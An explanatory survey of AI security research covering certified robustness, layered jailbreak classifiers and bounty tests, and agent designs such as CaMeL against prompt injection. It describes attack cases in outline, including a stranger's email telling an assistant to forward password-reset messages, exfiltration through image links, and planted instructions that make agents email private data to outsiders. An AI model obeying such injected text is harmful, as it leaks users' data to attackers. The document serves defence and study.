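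The defender has to choose σ, and no single value is best for both accuracy on clean photographs and certification at large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model that classified 86.6% of clean photographs correctly at a σ of 0.25 but had no certificates at radius 1. At a σ of 0.5, its accuracy on clean photographs fell to 73.5%, but it certified 28.6% at radius 1. The paper adds a second smoothed network that picks σ for each picture. The certificate then has to cover both the choice of σ and the classification, so its radius is the smaller of their two radii.

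### How much anyone can certify

Certified accuracy has improved a lot since 2019, mostly because classifiers got better at coping with noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, learn to remove noise, so the classifier receives a fairly clean picture. On ImageNet the combination needed no new training.

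The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for several radii. The 2025 figures come from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), except for the CIFAR-10 figures at radii 0.5 and 1.0, which come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

| Test | Radius | 2019 (Cohen) | 2022 (Carlini) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.4 |
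| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43.0 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 35.5 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49.0 | 71.1 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

The newer methods do better at the largest radii, but Carlini and colleagues' very large pretrained models still lead at the small ones. The 2025 teams tested on only 500 pictures, so differences of two or three points mean little.

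Networks with built-in limits have also grown, with up to 2 billion parameters in Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's *LipNeXt* (2026). At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the best models reached a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on ImageNet. At radius 1 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 22.4%, less than half of what smoothing achieves. Unlike smoothing's certificates, theirs need no sampling and have no 0.1% chance of error.

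These radii are smaller than the changes usually used to test adversarial training. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 is a change of length 1.74, well beyond the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. Developers can verify a model directly against changes of up to 8/255 per value, but certified accuracy is low. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255. An older 1-Lipschitz method in the same comparison reached 40.4% at 8/255 but classified only 54.8% of clean photographs correctly. The best adversarially trained model withstands the standard attacks on 75% of photographs and classifies about 94% of clean ones correctly. Some of that gap comes from loose proofs, but much of it is accuracy that the developers gave up to make a proof possible.

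### What a certificate costs

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on one graphics card. A majority vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no certified radius. Adding a diffusion model made certification slower. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reports nearly four minutes a picture for Carlini and colleagues' method and 52 minutes for the slowest diffusion method. Its own method trains a single network to denoise and classify, and takes 6 seconds with 10,000 copies or 53 seconds with 100,000.

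Few online services could wait even 6 seconds for each picture. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replaced the long certification with a quick check, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a small collection of ordinary pictures. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, full smoothing certified 70.1% of pictures using 2,000 runs of the network per picture. The quick check approved 56.1% using 51 runs per picture, 50 of which were used to choose the answer.

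To achieve this saving, Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee only that, averaged over many inputs, the check approves a changed answer at most 5% of the time. That may be enough for a service that attackers hit at random. It is less reassuring if attackers can choose which picture to alter, because they can look for ones in the 5%.

### Guarantees for language models

Noise works differently on text, because nobody can add a small amount of it to a word. SmoothLLM, an early attempt at a guarantee against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and goes with the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds:

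probability = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

N is the number of copies, and α is the chance that the random changes spoil the attack in any one copy. C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. The defence is much weaker against less fragile attacks. With ten copies, it holds 99.4% of the time when α is 0.8 but only 37% of the time when α is 0.4.

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack fails completely once k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice. Success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, both for automatically generated strings and for attacks written as ordinary sentences. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack still has a small chance of working after k changes. This is more realistic, but the chance has to be measured on known attacks,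 and certificates were supposed to remove that dependence.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, do not assume that attacks are fragile. Their method makes many copies of a prompt, keeping the fixed parts and randomly removing pieces of the rest, and takes a majority vote across the copies. Suppose an attacker changes 5 words out of 100, and each copy keeps only 10 words. Then 58% of the copies contain none of the attacker's words, so the attacker can affect at most 42% of the votes. If the model was safe on more than 92% of copies before the attack, it must still be safe on a majority afterwards.

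A model given only a tenth of a request will often misunderstand it, so Cheng and colleagues trained theirs to cope with missing text. On Llama-3, an open model from Meta, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. These figures come from tests, whereas the proof covers only prompts that differ by a limited number of changes from one the model already handles safely. It does not cover a request rewritten entirely as a story. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses the harder task of certifying a whole conversation.

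### Whether the guarantee covers the attacker

Real attackers do not have to stay within the radius. They can rotate a picture, put a sticker on the object or rephrase a sentence, and a certificate for small changes usually covers none of these. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that a certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same answer, not that the answer is right. For example, a classifier that answered "cat" to everything would earn a certificate for every picture.

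Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it can be measured only in a laboratory, where testers know the correct answers. In use, an input that an attacker has already altered may receive a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Certificates can also help attackers by showing which alterations will not change the model's answer, so Cullen and colleagues want developers to show certificates only to trusted users. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to drop other precautions, resulting in "security theater".

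Supporters of guarantees reply that only precise partial guarantees let researchers build up lasting results. No new attack can lower the 49% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues guaranteed on ImageNet in 2019, and later researchers have raised the figure and extended the method to other kinds of change. By contrast, a better attack could lower the published accuracy of a defence that has only been tested. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee improves security, and object mainly to how people present it and what they stop doing because of it.

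The case for mathematical guarantees seems good for research but weaker for products. A company whose attackers use stickers gains little from more theorems about tiny pixel changes, unless researchers also find a way to certify models against stickers.

### Guarantees for whole systems

Some researchers want proofs about everything an AI system does, not only how it classifies images. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that powerful systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that above some level of risk the developer should have to supply the evidence. The approach needs a mathematical model of the system's environment, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that can prove the system meets the specification. Britain's ARIA is among the funders of this kind of work.

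So far the programme has produced mainly a framework and a research agenda. The finished proofs cover narrow cases such as image classifiers, where the model of the world is a set of slightly altered pictures and the specification is that the classifier's answer must not change. No comparable guarantee appears to exist for a general-purpose agent working on the open internet.

Deciding what to prove is probably harder than writing the proofs. Sun and colleagues used an automated tool to put all of their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But for an assistant that reads email, someone would have to define mathematically which actions serve the user and which serve a stranger who wrote to the user, and describe how the people who receive the assistant's messages might respond.

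## The case for layered safeguards that make attacks expensive

Supporters of layered safeguards want to protect AI systems the way companies protect ordinary software, without waiting for a proof of safety or a model that nobody can fool. They point out that software has always had flaws, which companies manage by setting up several defences, paying people to hunt for weaknesses and fixing them quickly. By this standard, a defence works if breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain, even if someone with enough time and money could still get through.

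Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, reached this position through a proof that no fixed set of rules can block every harmful prompt. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adds that the proof doesn't help attackers find the prompts that get through. When a developer adds a rule, prompts that worked before may fail, and the attacker has to start searching again.

In June 2026 NIST published a routine based on this idea. Red teams search constantly for new harmful prompts, developers update the safeguards against each one, and the company prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev wants "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed attackers' resources. In conventional software, finding a flaw that nobody else knows about has often taken the resources of a state. Vassilev concedes that his goal will be harder to achieve with language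 models, because there are almost unlimited ways to hide a harmful request in innocent-looking text.

The routine works only if testing is continuous. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* that any change to a model, prompt or agent should automatically trigger a standard series of attacks.

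### Why retries matter

An attacker can usually try again, so a safeguard that stops 99% of attacks is weaker than it sounds. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1% per try, 100 tries | 63% |
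| 0.1% per try, 100 tries | 10% |
| 1% per try, 10 tries | 10% |
| 1% per try, no limit on tries, 5% chance of losing the account after each failure | 17% |

Cutting the number of tries by 90% helps about as much as making the filter ten times better. Account bans also help a great deal. In the last row, the company catches only one failed try in 20, yet the attacker would need about six accounts on average to succeed. Replacing a banned account is easy if a new one takes a minute to open, and much harder if it requires a payment card and proof of identity.

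Real attempts are not independent, because attackers improve their odds by learning from failures, while a filter that reliably recognises a trick will keep blocking it. Developers can measure the combined effect by letting an attacker retry. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. According to SC Media, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks.

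### How the layers work together

A request to a well-protected chatbot passes through several checks. An input classifier, usually a smaller language model, scores the request. Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse dangerous requests. While the chatbot writes an answer, an output classifier scores the text and can cut it off mid-sentence. Other software may monitor the numbers inside the model for signs that the conversation is harmful.

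The slower layers work after the conversation has ended. Staff can find and investigate users who keep setting off the classifiers, and close their accounts. They can also add any new tricks they find to the classifiers' training data. Each failed attack takes up the attacker's time and may improve the defence. Staff need records to do this, so Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5 and models at least as capable, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*.

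An extra layer helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 5% still get through, and the second filter adds no protection.

### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

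A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translated and paraphrased the requests, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks and invented new attacks. Anthropic trained the classifiers on this material and on a large set of ordinary harmless questions. To cover a new danger, developers can change the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

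Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

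One reported attack had seemed to succeed, until Anthropic found that a programming error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text. Attackers can exploit mistakes in the software around a classifier as well as in the classifier itself.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and covered chemical weapons. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

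For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 between them.

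The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic marker told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to judge the chemistry or try it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have blocked each trick as it appeared. The first difference matters less if the attacker already knows some chemistry.

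The programmer Simon Willison objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice needs correct answers at every step of a long process. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance at each step, and a partial answer was useless, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That is reassuring about novices, but an expert stuck on a single step needs only one answer.

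### A cheaper and stronger version

After the challenge, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that still worked. In both, the attacker disguised harmful material so that the request or the answer looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes made in response.

The first was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the request, so a disguise has to work on both at once. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The second change was to use two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal.

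The third change replaced the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*, which computes the same kind of weighted sum as the early spam filters, but from numbers the chatbot has already computed internally. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. On one open model it would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model would take about 8 billion. The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining the two kinds stopped more attacks than using either alone. The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where it combines both scores.

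Testers attacked four versions. Here a serious flaw is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Running cost (first version = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
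| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, adding about 1% by Anthropic's figures, down from 23.7%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The improvement in robustness is less certain because it is based on testers finding a single flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate they would have been expected to find about 3.7, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but the version of that system in the table refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

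Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without the probe either. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort. This suggests that a bounty measures what its participants can do in the time they are willing to spend, which may be much less than a determined group could do.

### Safeguards at other companies

OpenAI introduced layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts, so a harmless biology question should be less likely to need the second check.

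FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, compared the leading companies' models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 common jailbreak techniques and built 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced red-teamer built 500 more. The researchers counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in any one of five fields, four about weapons and one about cyberattacks.

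| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the real cost of an attack. Even so, $58 is too little to deter an attacker, and anyone blocked by one chatbot can switch to another. Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They recommend that other companies monitor models' reasoning and internal signals, and use separate filters on inputs and outputs.

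None of the test's attacks adapted to the model's responses. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded against the model more than half the time when it could keep retrying. The two tests used different tasks, but the gap suggests that resistance to fixed attacks is weak evidence of resistance to adaptive ones.

### Repairing a model under pressure

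Fable 5 soon gave an example of rapid patching. Within days of its release, Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying the model to foreign nationals (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and access returned about two weeks after the ban (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

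Accounts differed on how serious the bypass had been. Anthropic (2026) said the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the report at Anthropic's request, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

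In July Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for such disputes. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale fits the economic argument because it measures what an attacker gains. However, Anthropic has an interest in how governments rate its own failures.

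### Whether the filters can hold

Classifiers are machine-learning models, so attackers can fool them too. In a 2025 test of twelve published defences, attacks tailored to each one broke most of them. Linear probes might seem especially weak, since simple linear classifiers were the first models fooled by adversarial examples.

Defenders reply that those early attackers often had white-box access, whereas a user of a hosted chatbot has to get past every layer with the same typed message. Anthropic argues that a model's internal numbers are much harder to control than its final answer. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another.

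That last defence may be temporary. The two scores already differ widely, so attackers can look for disguises that reduce the model's ability less, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve.

Outsiders also find it hard to check these claims. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the system to protect it, and Anthropic ran most of the tests. Fable 5's safeguards on developing advanced language models were at first invisible to users. Anthropic apologised and made them visible after researchers protested, according to Fortune.

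Companies answer that publishing every detail would help attackers more than reviewers. They can instead give trusted outsiders access, as Anthropic did when it described the prototype's design to its paid testers and gave versions of its classifiers to British and American government institutes. FAR.AI's comparison shows that outsiders can also learn a lot through the ordinary paid service, without any company's permission.

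### The cost to honest users

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals a day on a service that receives 10 million questions daily. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers and probes blocked a larger share of harmless questions about chemistry and other sciences than of those about everyday subjects, so scientists bear much of the burden.

For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting that this would frustrate users. Biologists and security professionals complained. One practitioner told SecurityBrief UK that words central to routine defensive work often set off the safeguards. An attack on security software can therefore succeed in a sense even when it is blocked, if the filters added in response keep defenders from using the best tool.

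Anthropic reduced the effect of false alarms by sending blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. A system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The company can also adjust the margin as the classifiers improve, or relax it for professionals once it can reliably verify who they are. Whether the remaining false alarms are justified depends on the danger. Annoying a few thousand chemists is worthwhile if it stops a nerve agent, but hard to justify if it only blocks information that any search engine would turn up.

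### Models that nobody can patch

Layered safeguards depend on the developer running the model itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't see the conversations, ban users or recall old copies. FAR.AI's own researchers, for example, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, to write many of their test requests.

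Supporters of layered safeguards accept this and make a narrower claim. Safeguards on a hosted model matter to the extent that the model can do things open models can't, and Anthropic's severity scale rates jailbreaks on the same basis. Filters on the strongest models then give defenders time to fix software and prepare for open models to catch up. That time is useful, but it ends for each capability once open models have it, and better classifiers can't extend it.

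## The case for limiting what a deceived system can do

Layered safeguards aim to make a model hard to fool. Some security engineers instead assume that an attacker will eventually fool it, and design the surrounding software to limit the damage a fooled model can do. Computer security has long worked this way, because engineers often have to build reasonably safe systems from parts they don't trust. Similarly, a bank that lets each cashier pay out only small sums loses little when a con artist fools one of them.

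*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) urged machine-learning researchers to limit what a deceived system can do. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, had attacked machine-learning software used by millions of people, with full access to how it worked. Many of the weaknesses they found came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model would fail to stop an invalid input and the next would act on it. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

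Evtimov and colleagues concluded that defences against small pixel changes had done little to secure real systems, because few real attackers can make such changes. They wanted developers to work out who might attack a system and how a failure in one component would spread to the others. The spread of failures became a more pressing problem once language models could use tools.

### A stranger's email

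Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and send messages. A stranger emails the user a hidden instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages to the stranger and delete the originals. The model receives the stranger's text and the user's request as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow the instruction. The stranger needs neither a password nor access to the user's computer.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Without private data, the assistant has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only the user's own notes, the stranger's instruction never reaches it. If it can't send anything out, it may still follow the instruction, but the messages won't reach the stranger.

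The outgoing channel is easy to overlook, because an assistant can leak data just by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, and notes that the companies usually fixed them by closing the outgoing channel. But users can easily bring the three properties together again by connecting tools from several suppliers, and no single company can prevent this. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since attackers can retry.

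Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

The last property is broader than Willison's, because it includes actions such as deleting email, which can hurt the user even if no data leaves. An email assistant can satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders. Alternatively, it can read everything but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A third option, removing its access to private data, makes sense for a test environment but not for managing someone's inbox. An agent that needs all three properties at once requires supervision, usually by a person.

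David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre would rather limit what a deceived model can do than wait for a cure, because language models, unlike databases, have no enforceable boundary between instructions and data. He compares prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

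On this view, a designer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use, and should limit those tools with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. David C favors a simple version of this from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, could not search the user's inbox, because the stranger has no right to do so. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

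### Fixing the plan before reading the email

The Rule of Two takes abilities away from the assistant. Other designs let it keep them but settle what it will do before it reads anything a stranger wrote.

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and operates the tools but never reads the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails, including the stranger's instruction, but has no tools and so can't forward anything. It returns its results as named placeholders, which the privileged model can pass along without reading their contents.

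Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. If a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, a hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out its plan as intended but writes to the wrong person. The error is minor for a reminder but would be serious if the assistant were sending a confidential document.

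Their system, CaMeL (2025), was designed to close the gap. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle the request about Bob:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
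2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. The interpreter requires an answer in the form of an email address and gives it the same label, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

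These labels, called capabilities, record where each piece of data came from and who may read it, so a rule can also stop a confidential file from going to a familiar colleague who has no right to see it. The hidden instruction can't change the rules or the program, which already exists. The quarantined model can also be small enough to run on the user's own computer, in which case the company hosting the larger model never sees the emails.

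*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including CaMeL's. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The table applies the designs to the email assistant.

| Design | What the assistant does | What a hidden instruction can still do |
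|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise an email |
| Plan, then execute | Commits to its steps first, such as reading today's calendar and emailing it to the boss | Change the text of the email to the boss |
| Map-reduce | Gives each message to a separate model that may answer only yes or no, for example on whether it is an invoice | Get its own message counted as an invoice |
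| Dual model | Plans with one model and reads with another | Change a value, such as an address or a draft reply |
| Code, then execute | Writes its plan as a program, as CaMeL does | Change a value, unless a rule on data catches it |
| Context minimisation | Drops the user's prompt before writing the answer, in case the user pasted in something malicious | Influence the first lookup but not the wording of the answer |

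Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that every design stops the assistant from doing some tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they ask which narrower agents can be both useful and safe. They expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because a user's request usually determines which steps it should take.

### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

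Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for attackers, who plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks with little loss in task performance. Later tests also found that it stopped nearly all the attacks, but they measured a larger loss in task performance.

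*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that rewrote its injections after seeing which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. DRIFT, which like CaMeL restricts an agent's actions, cut the share of tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the rewritten ones.

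In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. It failed 22 others because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix. In a further 17, both CaMeL and the team's extension of it blocked the plan for breaking a security rule. A better model may not help much there, because the requests seem to conflict with the rules.

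Their extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs and can send a faulty one back for repair. It can enforce rules about order, such as getting a person's approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each action only just before it happens, so it can't easily express such rules.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a new weakness that arises when several CaMeL agents work together. In the demonstration, a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the second agent, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user. Although each agent had followed CaMeL's method correctly, the second agent wrote a program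 that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps the data from the receiving agent's planner. The table shows how often the benchmark's attacks succeeded when the team divided the benchmark's tasks among several agents.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
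| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strongest models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so CaMeL had little left to stop. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a score of 0% may reflect weak attacks. On 112 separate professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. The team had switched off CaMeL's rules on data, so these figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance, and the rules would probably lower completion further.

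Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to write its program without seeing the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, worked around this by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

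Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62, or 57%, when one success in five attempts was enough. The paper's summary gives the higher figure, but a user would need some way to tell which of the five attempts had worked.

Results also depend on how developers adapt the design. *INFUSE* (2026) applied a CaMeL-style rule to the commands that agents type into a computer's command line, and it hardly changed the attacks' success rate. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which left out most of CaMeL. Progent restricts an agent's tools to those that the user's request calls for. It lowered the share of completed tasks by at most 7 points in the AutoDojo tests, but by 64% to 75% on three of four models in the command-line tests.

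All these figures come from benchmarks, and none of the studies measured CaMeL in a commercial product. But the general approach has reached companies. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, notes that a valid login may give an agent access to a system without determining what it may do there. It tells security teams to keep agents' tasks within permitted bounds.

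### When the user leaves the decision to the email

A plan made in advance works only if the user's request specifies what to do. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave open. A request to change the user's address to a given one leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and recipient to the file, and "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves the actions themselves to the list. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded on 87.5% of requests of the to-do-list kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

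Defences that restrict actions also held up on open-ended requests, but often because they limited the agent to reading. A read-only agent can't carry out an attacker's instructions, but it may not be able to complete the user's to-do list either. Ma and colleagues think people typically leave details to their agents, so this limit affects much of what people want assistants for.

Even when a program is fixed, an attacker may be able to choose which of its branches runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The team tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model to confirm, but versions of the attack got past both checks.

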